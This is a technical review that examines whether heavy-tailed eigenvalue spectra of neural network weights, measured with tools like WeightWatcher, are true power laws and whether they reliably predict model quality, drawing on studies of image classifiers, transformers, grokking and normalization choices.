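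Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones made the changes visible. The difference matrix had a random bulk and some large singular values whose vectors failed the Porter–Thomas test. An auditor needs the starting weights to use this method, and developers seldom publish them. They are available if the model was fine-tuned from a public one, because the public model's weights are the starting weights.

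### Is the tail a power law?

A Hill plot shows whether a tail is straight on logarithmic axes by estimating its slope at each point. For a power law, the estimates stay level over a long range. Thamm and colleagues averaged the slope over windows of 20 eigenvalues and found no such range in their own dense networks or in AlexNet's second dense layer. In VGG19's third dense layer, the slope corresponds to an α of about 2 for intermediate eigenvalues and about 3 for the largest.

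They also tested each power-law fit formally by generating 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted law and refitting each one. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie at least as far from their own fits as the real eigenvalues lie from theirs. They then compared the power law with a truncated power law, which multiplies it by a decaying exponential so that the tail falls off faster. They rejected the plain power law if its p-value was below 0.05 or if the truncated version fit significantly better.

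| Layer | α | p-value of the power law | Truncated version significantly better? | Power law rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network with up to 1,024 units per layer, second layer | 2.51 | 0.002 | yes | yes |
| Small AlexNet, second convolutional | 2.14 | 0.96 | no | no |
| AlexNet, first dense | 2.29 | 0.0004 | no | yes |
| AlexNet, second dense | 2.25 | 0.0004 | no | yes |
| AlexNet, third dense | 3.02 | 0.999 | no | no |
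| VGG19, first dense | 2.27 | 0.001 | no | yes |
| VGG19, second dense | 2.19 | 0.0007 | no | yes |
| VGG19, third dense | 2.07 | 0.059 | yes | yes |

These exponents match Martin and Mahoney's to two decimals for all six AlexNet and VGG19 layers, so the dispute is about what the fitted number means. Martin and Mahoney tried five curves on each layer: a power law, a truncated power law, an exponential, a stretched exponential and a log-normal. Either the power law or the truncated power law always fitted best. Of the 32 image-classifier layers they list, the truncated power law fitted best in ten, all from the VGG family and all with an α below 2.2.

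Because the best of five curves can still be wrong, Thamm and colleagues tested whether a power law could plausibly have produced the data. For most layers, it could not. In four of the six rejected layers, a truncated power law was not significantly better than the plain version, so neither curve has good support there.

A rejected fit can still look close, however. The largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative shares is about 5 percentage points in the first dense layer of AlexNet and about 2.5 in the first dense layer of VGG19. With a thousand or more eigenvalues in the tail, a formal test can detect gaps this small. Thamm and colleagues still call the tails heavy.

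If the tail is real but not a power law, α can still describe how quickly the eigenvalues thin out over the fitted range, and Thamm and colleagues accept it as a heuristic tool in this sense. But its value then depends on which part of the tail is fitted, so it doesn't describe the tail as a whole. In VGG19's third dense layer, the values of α for the intermediate and the largest eigenvalues differ by half the width of the range from 2 to 4 that Martin and his colleagues associate with well-trained layers.

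The formal test results weaken the theoretical interpretation more. Martin and Mahoney assign trained layers to a class of random matrices whose entries follow a power law, because physicists use such matrices to model systems with correlations at every scale. As an illustration, they show that the spectrum of AlexNet's third dense layer closely resembles that of such a matrix, but that layer is the only one of the six AlexNet and VGG19 layers in the table that passes the test.

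*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), a theoretical paper that mostly accepts the heavy-tailed account, notes that trained weight matrices have heavy-tailed spectra but not heavy-tailed entries. The power-law entries in the model are only a stand-in for correlations between the ordinary entries of real weight matrices.

### Where transformers depart from the baseline

Large language models are transformers, which are made of many similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens (words or word fragments), and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the attention part, the Query and Key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, the Value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the Attention-Output matrix combines the results. In the feed-forward part, the Up-Projection matrix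 maps each token's vector into a larger space and the Down-Projection matrix maps it back. Some models add a Gate-Projection matrix.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared weight matrices from Bert, the 410-million-parameter Pythia and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with the Marchenko–Pastur law. In all three models, the Query matrices had larger outliers than the Attention-Output matrices, which stayed close to the random baseline. The Key and Value matrices they examined in Pythia and Llama also had clear outliers. In Pythia, the twentieth block had many more large singular values than the second.

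To test whether the outliers are related to language, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and recorded the inputs to each layer. They computed the main directions in which these inputs vary and measured how closely each of the layer's singular vectors aligns with one of them. An overlap of 1 is perfect alignment. In Bert's 768-dimensional space, chance would give a best match of about 0.1. In one of Bert's Up-Projections, the vectors outside the random range had overlaps above 0.5, while those inside it had much lower overlaps.

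The overlap between these outliers and the model's inputs is good evidence that training produced them, since independent noise would not line up with the inputs. It is weaker evidence that the model needs them. Each training step changes a layer's weights along the inputs the layer just received, so some alignment would appear whether or not the change was useful.

Some singular values fell below the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law in Pythia's Up- and Down-Projections and Llama's Gate- and Up-Projections. Many of the corresponding singular vectors also overlapped with the input directions. A layer almost completely suppresses a direction whose singular value is very small. Such values can stand out only in a matrix that is not square, because the random spectrum of a square matrix already extends down to zero. Llama's Key and Value matrices, which are not square, also had small outliers.

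Ordinary eigenvalues are more easily mistaken for small outliers than for large ones. Staats and colleagues set the noise variance equal to the variance of the whole matrix, including its large outliers, which places both edges of the predicted bulk too high. For example, if a matrix has four times as many rows as columns and the outliers account for a fifth of its variance, the calculated lower edge is 0.25 instead of 0.20, and ordinary eigenvalues between the two look like small outliers. The overlap with the inputs is therefore important, because it would be absent if these values were only noise.

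The tail exponent does not capture any of this because it describes only the upper part of the spectrum. Staats and colleagues also found that deleting the smallest singular values from the Up- and Down-Projections harmed Pythia more than deleting intermediate ones. A program that fits only the upper tail can therefore miss structure the model depends on.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, which makes it possible to see when the alignment appears. After 1,000 updates, the singular vectors with large singular values in a middle block already overlapped with the input directions in every type of matrix. The Query, Key and Value matrices later gained more overlap, while the Attention-Output matrix lost it, so a matrix that looks random at the end of training may have looked less random earlier. In the Down-Projection matrix, the vectors with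 the smallest singular values aligned only late in training.

The pattern also varies with depth. In a later block of Pythia, the Attention-Output matrix shows some overlap at its largest singular values, and the Down-Projection matrix shows none at its smallest. So Staats and colleagues overstate their finding when they conclude that the pattern is consistent across all blocks of all three models. The contrast between Query and Attention-Output matrices does hold in each model on average.

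More recent work on language models builds on these ideas. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to specialized subjects, still separates a random bulk from a learned signal and fits power laws to the tails, with α between 1.5 and 5. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) treats the importance of large singular values as established. It recommends examining individual layers and attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) rather than one spectrum for the whole model. The results for Pythia and Llama support that advice, since an average over all matrices would mix Query matrices that have changed greatly with Attention-Output matrices that look almost untrained.

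## Whether spectral statistics track quality across released models

People who download a model often can't see its training data and may have no good way to test the model. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Communications*, Martin and colleagues examined whether statistics of a model's weights could help these users judge its quality. They found that within many families of image classifiers, models with smaller weighted alpha were more accurate. The relationship is weaker among released language models, and it can reverse when a comparison mixes models of different depths.

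### The 2021 meta-analysis

In a study resembling a medical meta-analysis, Martin and colleagues downloaded hundreds of models, ran WeightWatcher on their layers and averaged each statistic over each model's layers. They then compared the averages with the accuracies that the models' publishers had reported. They trained no models and used no training or test data.

They measured agreement mainly with R² and Kendall's τ. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line accounts for, from 0 to 1. It ignores direction, so a statistic can have a high R² even if it rises where theory predicts a fall. Kendall's τ compares every pair of models. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Here a τ of 1 means that the model with the smaller value of the statistic is always more accurate, and −1 means that it is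 always less accurate.

The main results cover four series of image classifiers. Each cell gives R², then τ.

| Series | Models | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88, 0.79 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92, 1.0 | 0.90, 1.0 | 0.96, 1.0 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93, 1.0 | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.98, 1.0 |

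On VGG and DenseNet, the spectral norm does at least as well as weighted alpha, and it requires no power-law fit. Weighted alpha does better on the two ResNet series. ResNet-1K is the most informative series because its 19 models form 171 pairs. Weighted alpha misorders about 9 of these pairs, and each norm misorders about 18.

The smaller series provide much less evidence. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a statistic unrelated to accuracy would order the DenseNets perfectly one time in 24. For five models, the chance is one in 120. All three statistics order both of these series perfectly, so we can't tell from these rankings which is best. The count of six VGG models also seems to be wrong. With six models and no ties, τ cannot be 0.79 or 0.93, but it can with eight, the number of VGG models Martin and colleagues name beside their plot.

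Depth is another possible explanation. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, Martin and colleagues identify the shallowest model as the least accurate and the deepest as the most accurate. Any statistic that changes steadily with depth would rank these models well, whether or not it measured what the models had learned. The number of layers would be a natural baseline, but they do not report how well it predicts accuracy.

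The table also doesn't show that tail shape alone predicts accuracy, because weighted alpha includes the size of the largest eigenvalue. Martin and colleagues note that the plain average of α is less good at tracking trends in good models as depth changes. They recommend it instead for distinguishing well-trained from poorly trained models.

### Results across 27 groups of models

The supplement extends the comparison to 211 image classifiers in 27 groups, each with one type of architecture and one data set. Weighted alpha has a higher R² than the spectral norm in 18 groups and than the Frobenius norm in 17. Averaged over the groups, R² is 0.68 for weighted alpha, 0.66 for the much simpler Frobenius norm and 0.59 for the spectral norm.

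The averages combine very different results. For 12 ShuffleNets, a family of small classifiers, R² is 0.80 for weighted alpha and 0.06 for the spectral norm. For 12 VGG models, it is 0.27 for weighted alpha and 0.75 for the spectral norm, although weighted alpha reached 0.92 on the VGG models in the main table. In both groups trained to identify bird species, weighted alpha correlates with quality in the wrong direction, with τ of −0.33 and −0.20, while both norms have a τ of at least 0.87.

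Martin and colleagues also left out some unfavourable cases. They removed two EfficientNet models as outliers after looking at the plots, and an entire series of ResNeXt models because it showed no trend with the norms. Their summary includes only architectures for which the statistics correlated positively with test error. These choices make the statistics look more reliable than they would be for someone applying them to a new series without knowing the accuracies.

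Comparing different architectures is even harder. In the VGG models, α rises from about 2 in the early convolutional layers to about 5 in the later ones, then falls to between 2 and 2.5 in the dense layers. In the deepest ResNet, it stays near 2 until close to the last layer. In the DenseNets, it varies widely and reaches about 8. Martin and colleagues therefore advise caution when comparing very different architectures. This is a serious limitation for anyone with only one model of a new design.

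Across nearly 10,000 weight matrices, α was between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of cases and below 2 in another 10–20%. Most layers in published models thus fall in the range that counts as good under the theory. But by Prakash and Martin's later standard, the layers with α below 2 would be overfitted.

### GPT and GPT-2

Martin and colleagues compared a poor language model, OpenAI's GPT, with a better one, the smallest GPT-2. The two have the same architecture and number of layers, but GPT-2 was trained on more and better data. If smaller values indicate better models, all the statistics should be lower for GPT-2 than for GPT.

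| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 |

Weighted alpha is lowest for GPT, which would make it the best of the five models, ahead even of GPT-2 XL, which has four times as many layers. Martin and colleagues attribute this to scale collapse, their term for the unusually small spectral norms in a group of GPT's layers. The small norms lower weighted alpha even though the tails of these layers are not especially heavy.

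Taken by itself, α gives the expected result. Many layers in GPT have an α above 6, and some reach 12. In GPT-2 small, no layer has an α above 6, and the mean and median α are both lower than in GPT.

This is only one pair of models, and Martin and colleagues already knew which was better. The largest values of α are also in the range where the fit is unreliable. The average α hardly distinguishes the larger GPT-2 models. It is 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL, although Martin and colleagues describe this as a decrease with size. Weighted alpha does fall across these three models. An analyst would therefore need to know roughly how good a model was before choosing a statistic to judge it.

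The interpretation of individual layers is flexible too. Martin and colleagues examined a small ResNet before and after compression, which lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%. The average α was smaller before compression, as the theory predicts for the more accurate version. But two layers had an α far above 6 before compression, and none did afterward. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that compression improved the model, although its accuracy fell.

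### Simpson's paradox in a prediction contest

A statistic can rank models correctly within every group and still rank them wrongly when the groups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose that someone trains three shallow and three deep networks with different settings and gets these results:

| Network | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow A | 2.6 | 90% |
| Shallow B | 2.8 | 89% |
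| Shallow C | 3.0 | 88% |
| Deep A | 3.6 | 95% |
| Deep B | 3.8 | 94% |
| Deep C | 4.0 | 93% |

Among the shallow networks, a smaller α always goes with higher accuracy, and the same is true among the deep ones, so six pairs are in the right order. The nine pairs that combine a shallow and a deep network are all in the wrong order, because the deep networks have both a larger α and higher accuracy. Over all 15 pairs, τ is (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2. Choosing the network with the smallest α would give one with 90% accuracy, although all three deep networks are more accurate.

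Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in models from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The organizers had released about 150 image classifiers in ten groups. Within a group, the networks had the same depth but differed in training settings such as batch size. The six groups in Task 1 classified small photographs, and the four in Task 2 read house numbers.

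In Task 2, more accurate models had a lower α within every group but a higher α when the groups were combined. The spectral norm rose with accuracy within groups and fell with it overall. The table gives the average τ within groups, which is again positive when a smaller statistic goes with higher accuracy.

| Statistic | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average α | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Log spectral norm | −0.61 | −0.36 |
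| Weighted alpha | −0.11 | 0.53 |
| Distance between tail and fitted power law | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The results for α are fairly strong evidence for the theory, since α correlates with quality in the predicted direction in all ten groups and depth cannot explain this. But its τ varies a lot, from 0.10 to 0.87. Martin and Mahoney also chose to evaluate average α after a preliminary look at these models, and they excluded layers with an α of 8 or more from the average, though those layers are among the worst according to the theory.

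Martin and Mahoney argue that weighted alpha corrects for the paradox because it combines shape, which follows training settings, with size, which follows depth. The reversal does disappear in Task 2, but weighted alpha has almost no relation to accuracy within the groups of Task 1, with an average R² of 0.09, compared with 0.55 for α. They suspect that many of the Task 1 models are overtrained, since test accuracy tends to fall as training accuracy rises.

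The spectral norm is larger in the better models of all ten groups, the opposite of what one would expect from theories that bound a network's error by the size of its weights. In Task 1, it ranks models more consistently than α does if larger norms are taken to indicate better models. But an analyst could only know to interpret it that way after measuring the accuracy of similar models.

### Test accuracy and the generalization gap

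Many theories of learning concern the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on training data and its error on new data (test error). A model with a smaller gap can still make more mistakes on new data. For example, a model with 30% training error and 33% test error has a gap of 3 percentage points, while one with 10% and 20% has a gap of 10 points but a lower test error. The gap equals the test error for image classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, but language models usually have a training error well above zero, so the two measures differ.

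Yang, Theisen and colleagues, including Martin and Mahoney, tested 28 statistics on this distinction in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022). They trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, and the network's width and depth. They measured quality by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human reference translations.

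As training proceeded, the shape statistics generally followed BLEU better than the norms. The norms followed the generalization gap, and their correlation with quality often had the wrong sign. The shape statistics also performed well when only the learning rate or the amount of data changed. With more training data, some of them ranked the models almost perfectly.

During training, the decay rate of an exponential curve fitted to the spectrum had the highest median rank correlation, followed by the decay rate in a truncated power law. An exponential has a light tail, unlike a power law. These results support the idea that the shape of the spectrum reflects quality, but not that a power law is the right description of it.

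The relationship could reverse for badly tuned models. When Yang and colleagues compared the best settings for each amount of data, models that translated better had smaller values of the shape statistics, as expected. When they included networks trained with very large learning rates, Simpson's paradox appeared again. They note that researchers often have to keep poorly trained models from biasing such comparisons. An auditor cannot easily do this, because the auditor is trying to find out whether the model is poorly trained.

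Yang and colleagues then examined 51 released transformers, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They assumed that larger models in a series were better, rather than comparing the statistics with measured performance. Shape statistics still did better than norms, except for stable rank, which depends heavily on the size of the matrix, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation. Power-law statistics such as α did better here than the truncated versions, which Yang and colleagues attribute to longer training on more data.

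In a grid of 24 small BERT models with 2 to 12 layers and four widths, the decay rate of the truncated power law correctly ranked wider models as better but wrongly ranked shallower ones as better too. The distance between the tail and the fitted curve gave the expected order for both width and depth. Both statistics come from the same fit to the same spectra, yet a deeper model can look better or worse depending on which one is used.

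### Predicting accuracy without a theory of tails

Much simpler properties of the weights can also predict accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four data sets. Each classifier had 4,970 weights and its own randomly chosen training settings. The researchers then trained a program to predict a classifier's test accuracy from its weights.

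The predictor used 56 numbers per network, none of them based on eigenvalues. They were the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights in each of the four layers, and the same statistics for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. For each data set, the predictor, which was made of many small decision trees, learned from 15,000 networks and then estimated the accuracy of the others with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993.

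These figures are higher than most of the weighted alpha figures, but the tasks differ. The predictor was trained on thousands of similar networks with known accuracies, while weighted alpha follows a fixed formula. The small networks also varied widely in quality, and many did no better than guessing. Part of the predictor's success may come from recognizing failed training runs, which is much easier than ranking several good models.

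The predictor performed worse on networks unlike those it was trained on. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied it to networks trained on a different data set, τ fell from 0.85–0.93 to 0.60–0.80. They also applied a version that used only last-layer statistics to 216 larger ResNets, which had enough capacity to overfit. Its τ with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the three network widths. It correlated slightly better with training accuracy, possibly because training and test accuracy were nearly the same in the small networks used to train it.

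The experiment shows that weights contain a lot of information about accuracy, at least among small networks of one design. It also weakens one argument for the heavy-tailed account, the correlation between α and accuracy. Training changes the weights in many ways, and several of these changes can predict accuracy, so the correlation does not by itself show that heavy tails are important. A stronger case would need to show that α provides information about accuracy that simpler statistics miss.

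### Tests by other researchers

Most of the favourable evidence about α and model quality comes from a small group. Martin wrote WeightWatcher, and he and Mahoney co-wrote the meta-analysis, the contest study and the work on language models. Martin and colleagues say that Unterthiner's team validated their basic result, but that team did not test α, so its work supports only the general claim that weights contain information about quality. Thamm and colleagues obtained matching exponents, which confirms the measurement but not its connection with accuracy.

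The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes running WeightWatcher on successive versions of a language model during fine-tuning and using α to help adjust training and select models. The report shows that its developers found the tool useful, but it does not test whether α led them to better choices than they would have made without it.

In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested the link directly and rejected it. They trained 100 small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, within the range of 2 to 6 that they take as the theory's standard for good training. But a small share of the 10,000 untrained layers they generated also fell within that range.

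Mason-Williams and colleagues then replaced the weights of single layers in the trained networks with random ones. Resetting some layers to their starting weights had little effect on accuracy, although their α often moved far outside the range. Replacing other layers with newly drawn random weights severely reduced accuracy, yet α stayed near 5 in a noticeable share of cases. The researchers report that the findings also hold for larger models, including GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Pythia, but they name no recent large language models.

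If a network still works after a layer's trained weights are replaced with random ones, that is weaker evidence against α than they suggest. The replaced layer is untrained, so a poor α describes it correctly, and the result shows only that the network did not need what that layer had learned. The opposite failures are more damaging, because a random layer ruins the network but its α still classes it as well trained. Lowering the upper limit on α to 4 would exclude the random layers with an α near 5, but it would also exclude many of the properly trained layers in the same experiment.

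Mason-Williams and colleagues also show that statistics of size can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. In a simple two-layer network without biases, multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The largest eigenvalue rises a hundredfold in the first layer and falls a hundredfold in the second. Averaging the log spectral norm over the layers removes the effect, because the changes of +2 and −2 cancel, although Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that averaging does not help. The changes in weighted alpha cancel only if both layers have the same α. If α is 4 in the first layer and 3 in the second, the average rises by (4 × 2 − 3 × 2)/2, or 1, and a larger factor would raise it further. The plain average of α does not change under this rescaling.

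Their conclusion that these statistics are unrelated to performance or training is too strong. In their experiment, the trained layers typically had an α in the expected range and most untrained layers did not, so α carries some information about training. But it does not reliably show whether a particular layer works.

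## Experiments that change the training or the spectrum

A comparison of released models can't explain why a smaller α goes with higher accuracy, because the models also differ in depth, training data and much else. An experiment can change one thing and keep the rest the same. If two groups of networks differ only in batch size and their spectra differ consistently, batch size caused the difference. That result doesn't connect the spectrum with accuracy, because batch size could affect accuracy in some other way. To test this connection, researchers can edit the spectrum of a finished network and measure how much accuracy drops, or use α to decide how to prune or train a network and see whether the result is better.

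### Batch size in a small AlexNet

Martin and Mahoney trained a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They varied the batch size from 500 down to 2 and trained ten networks at each setting. The first dense layer had a random-like spectrum with batches of 500, separate spikes beyond the bulk with batches of 32, and a heavy-tailed spectrum with batches of 2. Reducing the batch size took the layer through the main phases of their 5+1 scheme while its shape and training data stayed the same.

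The layer has the same number of eigenvalues in every network, so matrix size can't be the reason here, though it may explain part of the difference between LeNet5 and AlexNet.

Martin and Mahoney did not retune the other settings, such as the learning rate, for each batch size, and the large-batch runs may not have converged. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them takes 100 updates with batches of 500 and 25,000 updates with batches of 2. After the same number of passes, the small-batch network has made 250 times as many updates, which gives its weights far more opportunity to move away from their random starting values. Martin and Mahoney report that runs ten times longer looked the same. This makes a lack of training time a less likely explanation, but ten times as many updates covers only a small part of the 250-fold gap, and longer runs don't address the learning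 rate. A fairer test would tune the settings for each batch size, train every network to the same training loss and then compare the spectra.

Networks trained with large batches often generalize worse when the other settings stay fixed, and Martin and Mahoney propose that the change in the spectrum explains this. The experiment can't confirm their explanation, because batch size changes both the tail and the accuracy. Small batches might improve accuracy through one mechanism and thicken the tail through another. The experiment does show that changing ordinary training settings is enough to move a layer from a random-like spectrum to a heavy-tailed one.

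### Grokking and a later collapse

A network sometimes fits its training data perfectly but does well on new data only after much more training, which researchers call grokking. Grokking is useful here because training accuracy is already perfect before test accuracy rises, so a statistic that moves with test accuracy must reflect something other than how well the network fits its training data.

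Prakash and Martin tracked α through grokking in two networks and kept training far longer than usual. The first has two hidden layers of 200 units and learns to recognize handwritten digits from only 1,000 images. Its starting weights are eight times the usual size, and the main runs use no weight decay, the standard penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The second is a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 113. In both networks, test accuracy rose late, as expected, and then fell again while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this collapse anti-grokking.

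| | Before generalizing | Near the best test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: training steps | about 100,000 | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| Digits: α in first and second layers | 5.0, 2.9 | 3.6, 2.3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| Digits: average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition: test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Modular addition: average α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

In the digit network, α fell towards 2 as the network began to generalize, and below 2 when generalization collapsed. This loosely matches the theory that α = 2 is optimal, but the average α was 2.9 at the best test accuracy, and the network was already getting worse by the time the average reached 2. Prakash and Martin describe α as an early warning, but they report that it fell below 2 just after test accuracy dropped.

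In modular addition, α came very close to 2 at the best test accuracy and then went back up. A change that reverses when test accuracy does is better evidence than a steady decline, because many quantities change steadily during a long training run. However, the result contradicts the proposal that an α below 2 indicates overfitting. Four of the eight matrices had an α below 2 at 97% test accuracy, and none did after the collapse. Prakash and Martin argue that this network strongly overfits in every phase and that the collapse is a kind of forgetting. They also warn that α may be unreliable after the collapse, when the spectra contain several other abnormalities.

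An analyst who saw only the average α of 3.9 for the modular addition network would therefore think it had not generalized yet, when it had generalized and then partly lost the ability. Accuracy also stayed well above chance in both tasks, although Prakash and Martin write that it fell back to chance. It was about 50% for digits, where chance is 10%, and 68% for modular addition, where chance is below 1%.

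Their main signal for the collapse is the correlation trap, a large eigenvalue that remains when the entries of the matrix are shuffled. Neither network had any traps before the collapse. Afterwards the digit network averaged 7.5 traps in its first layer and 1 in its second, and the transformer averaged 4.9 per matrix. The traps came with extreme individual weights, some of which reached −14.8 and 5.7 in the digit network's first layer, far outside the earlier range. A program could find such weights by listing the largest entries, without computing eigenvalues. Prakash and Martin do not report whether counting traps works better than this simpler check.

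They also looked at the input pattern that the first layer amplifies most. It resembled noise before the network generalized, a smooth ring when accuracy was highest, and a digit like an 8 after the collapse. They took the last pattern as a sign that the network had memorized particular examples. This interpretation relies on how one direction in one layer looks, but it suggests how learning that harms performance on new data can produce a large eigenvalue.

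When Prakash and Martin added a small amount of weight decay, the digit network kept nearly all its test accuracy and α stayed near 2 for a long time. Traps still appeared late in training, two in the first layer and one in the second. The second layer had one trap both in this network and in the one that collapsed without weight decay, so a trap does not by itself show serious damage.

Prakash and Martin compared their statistics with four others on the digit network:

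- the norm of all the weights
- activation sparsity, the share of units whose activation is below a threshold
- absolute weight entropy, which adds up −|w| log |w| over the weights
- approximate local circuit complexity, which measures how much the output probabilities change after one sets a tenth of the weights to zero

They conclude that these measures follow the earlier phases but do not clearly identify the collapse. The norm did better than this suggests in an additional experiment with smaller starting weights. It averaged 17.5 before generalization, 16.8 during it and 27.6 in the collapse, while α averaged 6.4, 2.7 and 1.4. The norm has no natural threshold for being too large, whereas α is supposed to have a critical threshold at 2. But the modular addition results show that this threshold does not carry over from one task to another.

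In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of grokking based on the weight norm. In their account, a network first fits its data quickly, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights towards a simpler solution. They trained networks from starting weights of different sizes and found that test loss rose roughly as the cube of the final norm, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. This account cannot explain Prakash and Martin's main digit runs, which generalized without weight decay while the norm grew and α moved in the expected direction.

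These results come from two small networks. Prakash and Martin give standard deviations and mention several random seeds, but don't say how many runs they did. Experiments on more tasks are needed to find out whether α usually falls below 2 in such a collapse, as it did with digits, or rises, as it did with modular addition.

### Heavier tails with a higher loss

A network's design can also produce a heavy tail. Most transformers contain LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. A newer alternative, Dynamic Tanh, passes every number x through γ·tanh(ax) + β, where a, γ and β are learned. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, very large inputs all produce nearly the same output. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with each method at five sizes and on several amounts of text, with three random seeds per setting,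 and ran WeightWatcher on the final models from one seed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | α with LayerNorm | α with tanh | Change in validation loss with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1 million | 5.37 | 3.14 | −27.3% |
| 64 million | 118 million | 4.18 | 2.76 | +18.8% |
| 124 million | 1 million | 5.42 | 3.77 | −9.6% |
| 124 million | 118 million | 4.27 | 3.25 | +12.8% |
| 354 million | 1 million | 5.06 | 4.30 | +4.3% |
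| 354 million | 118 million | 4.14 | 3.71 | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 1 million | 6.29 | 5.66 | +2.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 118 million | 5.24 | 4.59 | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | 1 million | 6.02 | 6.05 | +1.7% |
| 3.78 billion | 118 million | 5.44 | 4.04 | +27.9% |

The model with the smaller α was the worse one in seven of the ten comparisons, including all five with 118 million tokens. The largest contrast is in the last row. With tanh, 92.2% of the layers had an α below 6, which Verma counts as the power-law range, compared with 63.6% for LayerNorm. Yet the tanh model's loss was 27.9% higher. It also correctly predicted the last word of a story passage only 0.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for LayerNorm, though both scores are very low.

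For a fixed design and size, increasing the training data from 1 million to 118 million tokens lowered α in all ten cases, as the theory predicts. In the 64-million-parameter LayerNorm model, the same increase reduced the loss from 9.38 to 3.63. So α can track the effect of more data within one design but still rank two designs in the wrong order. This failure is harder to explain away than the reversals caused by differences in depth, because the two models in each row have the same depth, width and training data.

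Verma's explanation is that tanh, because it is bounded, forces structure onto the weights, which prevents memorization when data is scarce but hinders learning when it is plentiful. In the smallest model, about half the inputs to tanh were in its flat region when there was little data, compared with 23% when there was more. Weight norm, a simpler statistic than α, would not have been a much better guide to loss. With 354 million parameters and 118 million tokens, the tanh model had a smaller weight norm and a smaller α, but its loss was still 13.4% higher.

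The runs lasted 5,000 steps, and even the setting with the most tokens per parameter had fewer than 2, when about 20 is the usual recommendation. A supporter of heavy-tailed self-regularization could therefore object that none of these models was well trained. When Verma doubled the number of steps for the smallest model with 118 million tokens, the gap between the tanh model's loss and LayerNorm's fell from 19% to about 11%. But the tanh models have a smaller α than the LayerNorm models, while the theory predicts a larger one if they are further from convergence.

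The statistical evidence is also uneven. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for the largest model's higher loss is 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the smallest model with 118 million tokens, it is 0.020. The spectra come from a single seed, although α differs in the same direction in nine of the ten rows.

Measuring α in a LayerNorm model trained with strong dropout would help to identify the cause. Verma found that LayerNorm with dropout, which switched off half the units at random during training, had almost the same loss as tanh in the smallest model with 118 million tokens (4.30 against 4.31). However, Verma analyzed the spectra of only the plain LayerNorm and tanh models. If dropout also lowered α, the cause would probably be strong regularization in general; otherwise, it would be the bounded function itself.

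### Deleting singular values

Changing the training always changes many things about a network together. Deleting singular values alters a finished network in a known way and leaves everything else alone. If W is the sum of the components s_k u_k v_kᵀ, where s_k is a singular value and v_k and u_k are its input and output directions, deleting component k changes the layer's output for an input x by

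s_k (v_k · x) u_k.

The average squared change is s_k² times the average of (v_k · x)². A component therefore matters to the layer's output if it has a large singular value or if the inputs are large in its direction. For example, the average squared change is 9 when the singular value is 3 and the average squared input along v_k is 1, and also when they are 0.5 and 36. The weight spectrum includes the singular values but not the size of the inputs in each direction.

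How much a change matters to the whole network depends on the loss. Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, uses a standard approximation in which the loss near the end of training is a bowl with different steepness in different directions:

L(w) ≈ L_min + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ H (w − μ).

Here w lists all the weights, μ is the bottom of the bowl and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature. Deleting one component moves the weights by a distance s_k. If they start at the bottom, the loss rises by about ½ h_k s_k², where h_k is the curvature in that direction. This approximation is most accurate for small changes, so it is only a rough guide to deleting a large component or many at once.

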